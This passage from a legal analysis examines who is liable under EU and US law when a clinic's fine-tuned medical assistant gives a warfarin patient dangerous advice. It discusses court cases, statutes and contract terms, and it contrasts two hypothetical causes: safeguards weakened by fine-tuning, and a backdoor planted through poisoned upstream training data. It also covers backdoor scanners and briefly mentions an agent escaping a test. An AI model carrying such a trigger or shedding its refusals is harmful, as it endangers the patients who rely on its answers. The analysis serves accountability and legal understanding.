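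The omnibus made breaches of both cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. No one can be fined for breaching these duties until Article 25 applies.

#### Exceptions that could matter for medical products

For AI in regulated products, the omnibus allows the Commission to limit some high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, where the product's safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. A company that makes medical software therefore doesn't yet know exactly which of the Act's duties will apply to it in 2028.

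If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them. If it significantly changes the design, all the rules apply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

This gives suppliers a reason to leave old models unchanged. A firm that discovers in 2029 that its assistant has lost a safeguard might hesitate to retrain it, because the repair could count as a significant design change and trigger a full assessment. The omnibus does not define "significant". In a notice republished in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidelines during 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. These could also clarify what counts as a significant design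 change if they explain how it relates to a substantial modification.

#### A rule about lost safeguards that already applies

The new ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, and it can cover a modifier regardless of how much computing power the modification used. It prohibits placing a system on the market if its training or design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them. Possible safeguards listed in the recitals include refusal training and output filters. A firm that fine-tunes an image generator, accidentally weakens its refusals and sells it without adding other protection could therefore break the law. For this one kind of harm, the Act makes the provider responsible for the finished system's safeguards, including those that came with the upstream model.

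### The clinic's assistant under both sets of rules

The clinic's supplier did not become the provider of the general-purpose model, because its fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of the threshold amount of compute. The upstream developer remains the provider, and must supply documentation unless the open-source exemption applies. If the documentation is missing, the supplier has the right to complain to the EU's AI Office, which supervises model providers.

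The supplier, however, is the provider of the assistant regardless of Article 25, because it built the system and sells it under its own name. Whether the system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. An assistant that only books appointments probably isn't high-risk. If it answers patients' questions about their medicines, it may well be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, in which case the high-risk rules will apply to it from August 2028. Medical device law is separate and already applies.

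Once the high-risk rules apply, they should help most if fine-tuning removed the safeguard. The supplier would have to assess the risks of the finished assistant, and it could not do that properly by relying on tests of the upstream model. The rules would help much less if the cause was a backdoor, because the upstream developer would only have to share the failure modes it knew about, and it didn't know about the backdoor. An assessment of the assistant would probably miss the trigger too.

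The clinic remains a deployer if it only switches the assistant on. Once Article 25 applies, the clinic could become the provider of a high-risk assistant by selling it to other clinics under its own brand or by retraining it on the clinic's messages in a way that affects compliance. If the assistant was not originally high-risk, using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first could also make the clinic its provider, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

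In December 2026, these rules do little for the patient on warfarin. The supplier had to make sure she knew she was dealing with an AI system, but the Act's high-risk rules did not yet require it to test the answer she received. Once they do, a breach will lead to fines and corrective orders, but any compensation will have to come from other laws.

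## Who pays for harm under the EU's new product liability rules?

Product liability law will usually give the patient on warfarin her best route to compensation from the companies behind the assistant. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software, so she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

As first published, the directive covered products that reached the EU market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules covered those that reached it before that date, so neither covered products launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

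An assistant launched in 2025 therefore stays under the 1985 directive, which didn't make clear whether software was a product. Retraining the assistant in 2027 could bring it under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one. For simplicity, suppose the clinic's supplier launches its assistant in January 2027, in a country that has adopted the new rules.

### Was the assistant a defective product?

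Article 4(1) lists software among products. The recitals add that this includes AI systems, whether customers download them or use them over the internet. The recitals exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book, and "mere source code".

A supplier might argue that the patient was harmed by information, because the assistant only gave her advice. That argument looks weak, because the software produced the advice in response to her question, whereas an e-book has the same content for every reader. An upstream developer might also argue that a file of weights is only information. But a component can be any intangible item built into a product, and the assistant can't work without the weights. Courts have not yet ruled on either argument under the new rules.

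A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. What the public can expect depends on the product's purpose, its foreseeable use and the needs of its users, and expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices. Telling patients to check every answer with a pharmacist would not make an otherwise defective AI assistant safe.

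This test measures a product against what people can expect, while researchers measure safety drift against the upstream model. A fall in the refusal rate therefore does not prove a defect, and an assistant that scores as well as the upstream model could still be defective if both give dangerous answers about warfarin.

The directive sets no acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide whether one dangerous answer in a thousand is too many. After one patient proves a defect, the next may have an easier case. A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, and every copy of a released model has the same weights.

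### Which losses count?

Only individuals or those acting in their place, such as an insurer that has already paid, can claim. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the destruction of data not used for work, and damage to property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work. The patient could recover her medical costs and lost wages. Whether she gets anything for pain depends on national law.

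The rules do not cover pure financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination by themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not for money the agent loses. People turned down by a discriminatory loan adviser, like the one that Seth and colleagues tested, would have no claim under these rules and would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

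### Who can the patient sue?

The supplier is the assistant's manufacturer, because it developed the product and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components it built in. The upstream developer is liable as a component manufacturer if a defect in its model made the assistant defective. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

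The clinic is not a manufacturer if it only uses the assistant. The patient might argue that the clinic is a distributor because it supplied the assistant to her, but a distributor can generally avoid liability by naming its own supplier within a month of her request. She can still sue the clinic for poor care under national law.

If the supplier and the developer are both liable, Article 12 lets the patient collect the full amount from either. For example, if a court awards her €50,000 and the supplier has gone bankrupt, the developer must pay all of it, even if the supplier was mostly to blame. A defendant that has paid can seek a contribution from the others under national law, though in some cases a contract can waive that right. No contract between the companies can reduce what they owe the patient.

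#### Is fine-tuning a substantial modification?

Some firms fine-tune a finished product instead of building a new one. Under Article 8(2), such a firm becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Article 4(18) looks first to product safety law for the definition of a substantial modification. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

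1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment.
2. It makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a new or different way.

Neither condition mentions computing power. The AI Act's one-third threshold is unlikely to decide whether a modification is substantial under the liability rules, because it only determines who is the provider of a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples could count as a substantial modification if it turned a general chatbot into a medical adviser and made its answers more dangerous.

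Drift measurements could help prove the second condition. A fall in the refusal rate as large as the one Seth and colleagues measured after training on legal text would be good evidence of increased risk, but a fall of two or three points could be noise.

Under the first condition, fine-tuning a model for medicine may not count as a substantial change if the original developer predicted in its risk assessment that customers would do this, however much damage the change does. A firm that sells the result under its own name is still a manufacturer, so the gap mainly concerns people who modify a product and pass it on under its original name.

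People normally have three years to claim from when they learn, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation expires ten years after the product's launch, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### Does the developer still control the model?

A manufacturer is normally not liable for defects that arise after it releases a product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within its control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. It also has control over any modification or addition of components that it carries out, authorises or consents to.

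A company that hosts a model clearly meets this definition. It can replace the model at any time, and when it offers fine-tuning, it modifies the model on its own machines.

The law is less clear for released weights, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Since the definition requires only the ability to supply updates, a patient could argue that publishing one is enough. The recitals support the opposite view for security updates, because they exempt manufacturers when installation is beyond their control.

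An open licence is a harder case because it expressly permits anyone to modify the model. Read literally, that permission authorises every modification, so the developer could be liable for defects in thousands of derivatives it has never seen. Under the recitals, merely making integration possible or not prohibiting it does not count as consent, but an open licence does more than either.

A court could avoid this result by requiring consent to the particular modification. That seems the better reading, because Article 8(2) applies only to modifications outside the original manufacturer's control. If a general licence amounted to control, the article would hardly ever apply to openly licensed software.

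#### Free and open-source models

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading it to a public site does not remove the exemption unless the upload is part of a commercial activity. If a company builds exempt software into a product, the injured person can sue that company but not the software's author.

A university group that shares a model for research is probably exempt, but a company is not if it charges for its model or demands personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Many open-weight models are harder to classify, because companies give them away partly to attract customers to paid services. Free supply can still be commercial, so these companies can't count on the exemption.

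A model's licence might also disqualify it from the open-source exemption. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely run, study, change and redistribute. A licence that bars certain users or uses may not fit that description. It is also uncertain whether a model fits if its developer publishes the weights but not the training code or data.

### How does she prove her case?

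The patient must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but Article 9 helps her get evidence. She must first show that her claim is plausible, and a copy of the conversation and her hospital records would probably be enough. The court must then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results, within limits that protect trade secrets.

This disclosure duty applies only to defendants. National law governs disclosure by anyone else, so if the claimant sues only the supplier, she may not get the developer's training records. A defendant may have to compile existing information into a new document, but apparently not run a new experiment. So the claimant could get the supplier's saved answers, but might have to pay an expert to fine-tune a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison.

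Article 10 also allows a court to presume some of what she has to prove. The defendant can rebut each presumption with evidence.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
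| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of them is likely |

The last presumption should matter most in AI cases. The recitals name machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and the patient can rely on this presumption without explaining how the model works. The typical-harm presumption could also help her, since doctors would expect bleeding when someone on warfarin takes ibuprofen.

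The first presumption won't help her if the supplier never ran safety tests, because it would have no results to disclose. The second might help if a safety law required those tests. For medical software, the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply until August 2028, so before then she would have to rely on medical device law.

### Who is liable in each version of the clinic's story?

The patient can win against the supplier without knowing whether fine-tuning removed a safeguard or someone planted a backdoor. The assistant gave the same dangerous answer in either case, and the supplier is liable for the whole product. The cause matters when the companies raise defences under Article 11. The table shows the likely results.

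| Company | Lost safeguard | Backdoor planted before release |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the assistant | Liable | Liable, unless nobody could have discovered the backdoor |
| Developer that hosted the fine-tuning | Uncertain | Liable, with the same exception |
| Developer that released weights commercially | Probably not liable | Liable, with the same exception |
| Developer of a non-commercial open-source model | Not liable | Not liable |

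#### The lost safeguard

The supplier has no good defence. It can't argue that the defect arose after launch, because the safeguard was already missing when the assistant launched. It also can't argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because rerunning the developer's tests would have revealed it.

A developer that released the weights is in a much better position. It has to show only that the defect probably didn't exist at release, and its safety report, in which the model nearly always told people to check with a doctor or pharmacist, is good evidence of that. It can also use a defence for component manufacturers, which applies when the defect comes from the design of the final product. This defence fits well because the supplier chose the training data and decided to let the assistant answer patients.

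The patient could reply that the model was defective from the start because its caution was so easy to remove. Fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of a model released for that purpose, and researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. But people may not be entitled to expect a durable safeguard when nobody knows how to make one. Hossain and colleagues broke even models that other researchers had hardened.

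If the developer hosted the fine-tuning, it can't argue in its defence that the defect arose later, because the modification was within its control. It might still avoid liability by arguing that the defect was due to the supplier's instructions, another defence open to component manufacturers. The supplier uploaded the nurses' messages and asked for a model that imitated them, which looks very much like an instruction. But the developer chose the training method and may have run its own safety check before releasing the model, so a court could decide that the defect wasn't due to the instructions alone.

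#### The inherited backdoor

In this version, a criminal poisoned the developer's training data, so the model was already defective when the developer released it. The developer can't blame the assistant's design. Under Article 13, a third party's actions do not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, so the criminal's role doesn't help either company.

If someone instead tampered with a copy of the weights after release, the developer could show that the version it released did not have the defect. The supplier would then be liable, but the developer would not.

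The supplier probably can't use the defence for firms that modify a product, which applies when the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. That defence is meant for a firm that becomes a manufacturer only by modifying an existing product, but the supplier built a new product and is responsible for the components inside it.

Even that firm would find it hard to identify an unaffected part of a language model. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A firm that used LoRA could argue that the backdoor is in the original weights, which it did not change, but the model uses those weights together with the ones LoRA adds to produce its answers. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, further training also weakened the backdoors, so it did affect them.

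The best defence for the supplier and the developer is to prove that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a supplier is not excused by never having heard of backdoor scanners. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, so an ordinary backdoor of that kind is probably discoverable, though one that works only with a secret cryptographic signature probably isn't.

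The clinic's backdoor is a harder case. Comparing answers about several brands of painkiller would have exposed it, but only a tester who already suspected it would have made that comparison. The directive doesn't specify whether a defect is discoverable if a suitable test exists but nobody would know to run it.

Keeping control of a model may also weaken this defence over time. The relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes available while the product is within the manufacturer's control, so a host may have to keep up with new detection methods for years after launch.

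If the upstream model was non-commercial open-source software, the supplier can't recover anything from the model's developers under the directive. A firm that builds on a free research model therefore bears the full risk of any backdoor in it.

### Which countries have adopted the rules?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and five had made no known progress.

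Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person suing a private company will generally have to rely on existing national law, because directives don't directly impose duties on private parties.

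The national laws won't be identical. Finland plans to leave out the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive allows, while Germany is keeping it. A supplier could therefore be liable for the same hidden backdoor in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden also propose a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" requirement, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. Denmark's draft lets courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's doesn't, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

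### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped claimants get evidence and prove causation in claims based on fault, including some for losses that product liability law doesn't cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split on 22 October 2026 over reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right, who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

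The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't compensate victims. Once the EU's new product liability rules apply, a company whose defective AI product injures someone will be strictly liable, just as the maker of a defective phone charger would be.

The case for a new law is stronger for harm that those rules don't cover, such as the rejected loan applications. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the development and testing of AI. The current rules may not help someone harmed by an agent that escapes from a test, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei also discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. The product liability rules only partly resolve this, because they let the patient collect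 from any liable company but leave national law to decide how the companies split the cost.

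## How does US law divide responsibility between developer, modifier and deployer?

If the clinic were in the United States, the patient would sue mainly under state law, much of which judges have made case by case. The EU's new rules list the companies she can sue, but an American court would have to decide how older rules about cars and machinery apply to a fine-tuned model. Two federal trial courts have begun to consider related questions in cases about a companion chatbot and a hiring tool, but neither has decided who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's model.

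### The rules a court would start from

California's Civil Code sets out the general duty of care behind negligence claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill. In Florida, someone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others and is in a position to control it has a duty of care, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in its *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A developer that offers a model for fine-tuning would struggle to argue that a loss of safeguards was unforeseeable, because researchers have reported such losses since 2023. But once it has published the weights, it can argue that it no longer controls the risk.

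Strict liability for defects applies only to products. Many courts follow the Restatements, which are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics. Florida has adopted section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which gives physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. The third Restatement also covers things such as electricity if they are distributed and used enough like physical goods. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, so a company has an obvious defence when its software harms someone by giving bad advice.

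Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers companies that supply a component of someone else's product. The supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that supplies a sound component and takes no part in the integration is not liable under this rule.

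A seller may also have a defence if someone substantially altered its product after the sale. Section 402A applies only if the seller expects the product to reach the user without substantial change and it does. States differ on whether a seller remains liable after a change it could have foreseen. That difference could decide a case about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes how a model behaves and many developers expect their customers to do it.

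### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier developed a language model called LaMDA. In May 2025 the court dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows only which claims were legally possible.

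The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply. The court treated it as a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots wrote, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to exclude indecent content. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as extending to chatbots an approach that courts had already applied to social media.

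The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. The court said it was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. This left the question open, and other AI companies sued over dangerous answers will probably raise the same defence.

#### Google as an upstream supplier

Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app. The court agreed that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the product couldn't have existed without Google's specialised chips. The court held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer.

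The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a seat maker had worked with a car company on the design. That alone did not count as substantial participation in integrating the seats into the car. An upstream developer that only answers a customer's technical questions could rely on the same reasoning.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. She pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of its models, and to computing services that Google had adapted to Character Technologies' needs. The court let this claim proceed too. A developer could therefore face a greater risk of liability if its tests reveal a danger and it then helps a customer build a product with the same model. The risk from this claim is much lower for a developer that publishes weights and never learns of the customer.

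Google told reporters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No jury decided whether that was true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court dismissed her case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other plaintiffs can still cite the 2025 ruling in their arguments, but it comes from one trial court and other courts don't have to follow it.

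### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley is African American and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

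Federal employment laws prohibit discrimination by employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that these laws didn't cover it because it only sold software. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting candidates, to its tools. The court drew no distinction between rejection by software and rejection by a person.

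At the hearing, the judge had described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as their agent. The tool resembles a backdoor because the deployer can't see the hidden rule. But the court said a company that sells spreadsheets isn't an agent when an employer uses one to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

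The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. It let his disparate impact claims proceed. These claims challenge practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever their purpose. A firm whose fine-tuning accidentally makes a hiring model discriminate could therefore face this kind of claim.

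#### One vendor, many versions

In the part of the case most relevant to modified models, Workday argued in 2024 that its tools varied too much from employer to employer for Mobley to challenge them as one practice. The court replied that so many rejections, across many industries, made it plausible that a common component discriminated.

In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The court had already provisionally allowed applicants to join a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have done so. In November Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to refuse Mobley's request for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built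 the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

People harmed by different derivatives of one upstream model would need evidence that the harm came from something the derivatives share, because each derivative behaves differently. A backdoor in the original weights could be such a common cause. Claims over lost safeguards would be harder to treat together, because the loss varies with each firm's fine-tuning data and settings.

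The agency theory rests on the wording of employment laws, so it does not automatically apply to a lender or a clinic, and the patient on warfarin could not simply rely on it.

### Laws that name modifiers

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else, such as another company that developed, modified or used the AI, was more at fault.

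#### Colorado's definition of a modifier

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the Act from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), then replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

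The replacement covers technology that materially influences decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers documentation that includes the technology's intended uses and known limitations, and tell them about material updates. A developer has to describe only limitations it knows about, so one that never retested a fine-tuned model could have less to disclose than one that did.

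As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters the use a system's maker intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for. Anyone whose modification brought a system under the law counted as its developer. An earlier developer no longer counted as one if an unaffiliated party's modification changed the system's use in this way.

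Because this definition depends on purpose, a firm that turned a general chatbot into a loan adviser would become a developer, even if the chatbot stayed as safe as before. But a firm that retrained an existing loan adviser and accidentally made it discriminate would not have made a substantial modification, because the use stayed the same. The retraining could fall under the bill's second category, "material update", which included changes to a model's parameters that the developer knew, or should have known, were likely to affect its performance. The bill required notice to deployers of material updates.

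The enacted law creates no new right for individuals to sue. In suits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, however, it makes each company responsible according to its relative fault and does not hold a developer liable if the deployer used the technology for an unintended purpose, as the law firm Finnegan explains. A developer therefore has good reason to define the intended uses narrowly. The state's attorney general enforces the rest of the law, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

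#### Laws about the largest models

Modifiers played a larger part in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor their derivatives posed unreasonable risks of catastrophic harm. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The upstream developer would therefore have remained partly responsible for most fine-tuned copies, although the bill covered disasters, not an individual patient's injury.

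EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes SB 53, which California passed in 2025, as a pared-down version of that bill. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any the developer uses to fine-tune an existing model. The clinic's upstream model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would be well below it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also targets developers of the largest models.

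The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, is closer to the clinic's case. As introduced, it would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability rules, and would make a deployer that substantially modified a system liable as a developer.

### Can federal law override the states?

Federal law can override state law under a doctrine called pre-emption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws at the end of November 2026 were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute.

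President Trump's December 2025 order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal regulation pre-empts laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this. The lawsuits against Colorado's original law did not settle the question, because the state rewrote the law before any court ruled.

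The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill itself would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable law and state rules for deployers and users.

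Negligence and product liability are generally applicable law, so the patient's main claims would probably survive the bill. A new state law requiring firms to publish safety tests after fine-tuning would be more likely to be preempted, particularly if courts treated the firms as developers. On 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and that states be allowed to keep more protective rules. Democrats take control of the House in January.

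### The clinic's assistant in an American court

Suppose the patient sues in Florida. The supplier's and the clinic's general duty to take reasonable care is well established, but how the law applies to fine-tuning specifically is almost entirely conjecture. The table gives the most likely results under current doctrine.

| Company | Lost safeguard | Backdoor planted before release |
|---|---|---|
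| Supplier of the assistant | Strong negligence claim | Weak negligence claim; strict liability is possible |
| Developer that hosted the fine-tuning | Uncertain | Possibly liable for a defective component |
| Developer that released the weights | Probably not liable | Possibly liable for a defective component |
| Clinic | Depends on how carefully it chose and supervised the assistant | Same, but the claim is weaker |

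The supplier's liability depends much more on the cause of the failure than it does under the EU's rules. If fine-tuning removed the safeguard, the patient can argue that a careful firm would have repeated the developer's tests, which were cheap and would have revealed the problem. If the cause was a backdoor, even a firm that ran every ordinary test would probably have sold the same assistant, so she would struggle to prove negligence.

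Strict liability would avoid that difficulty, but only if the assistant is a product. She would argue that its design was defective because it answered questions about medicines without checking for dangerous combinations. The supplier would reply that she was harmed by words, which are expression rather than a product. *Garcia* helps her only partly. The age checks and content settings in that case were features of an app, while the caution that fine-tuning removed was a tendency in how the model chose its words. A court could reasonably treat that tendency as either design or expression.

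The backdoor might be easier to fit into product law. Under the third Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful its maker was. Nobody at the upstream developer intended the model to recommend that brand of ibuprofen. But manufacturing defects typically affect only a few items, and this flaw is in every copy.

A developer that released a sound model and had no part in the fine-tuning has two good defences to the lost-safeguard claim: its component was not defective, and the supplier substantially changed it. The patient could argue that the developer should have warned customers that fine-tuning can remove the model's caution, but she would need evidence that a warning would have changed what the supplier did. If the developer hosted the fine-tuning, it carried out the harmful training on its own machines, which looks like participation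 in the integration. But a developer whose standard service trains on whatever customers upload might be no more involved than the seat maker was.

Those defences are much weaker against the backdoor claim, because the defect was already in the model when it was released. The developer would probably argue instead that weights are not a product. If it gave the weights away, it could also argue that the third Restatement's definition of a product covers only things distributed commercially. Character Technologies charged for a premium version of its app, so *Garcia* offers little guidance on a free model.

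The clinic would probably argue that it relied on the supplier. That argument would be stronger if the clinic had asked for the results of safety tests on the fine-tuned model, and much weaker if nurses had already reported dangerous advice.

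## What do contracts, licences and documentation pass down the chain?

Whichever company pays the patient on warfarin will try to recover the money from another company in the chain, and the contracts between them will affect how much it gets back. If the clinic's supplier had fine-tuned a hosted model instead of a downloaded one, then under the standard terms it could recover little from the developer and might have to reimburse the developer.

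### The terms of two hosted services

A warranty is a contractual promise about what the buyer is getting. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants to business customers that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, and otherwise supplies it "as is". Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim any promise that answers are accurate or error-free. Neither company warrants that a model will still urge caution after fine-tuning.

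| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When does the developer indemnify the customer? | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Does modification end that indemnity? | Yes, for claims arising from modification by anyone except OpenAI | Yes, for claims arising from the customer's modifications or data |
| When does the customer indemnify the developer? | Claims related to the customer's application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to use that breaks certain rules |
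| What is the cap on other liability? | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months |
| Does the cap apply to indemnities? | No | No |

A newer OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks such terms, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the agreement, and its automated summary gives the same 12-month cap.

The developers' indemnities cover claims such as copyright infringement, not a patient's injury. Fine-tuning can weaken even that protection. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older agreement, excluded claims arising from "fine-tuning, customization, or modification" by others. The 2025 agreement mentions only modification, so it is unclear who counts as modifying a hosted model when the customer supplies the examples and OpenAI runs the training. During the first copyright cases over generative AI, the NZ Herald reported that Google's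 indemnity did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, add that a customer loses the indemnity for a model's answers if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files or ignored relevant safety features. They also state the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and make the customer responsible for complying with the law in medical settings.

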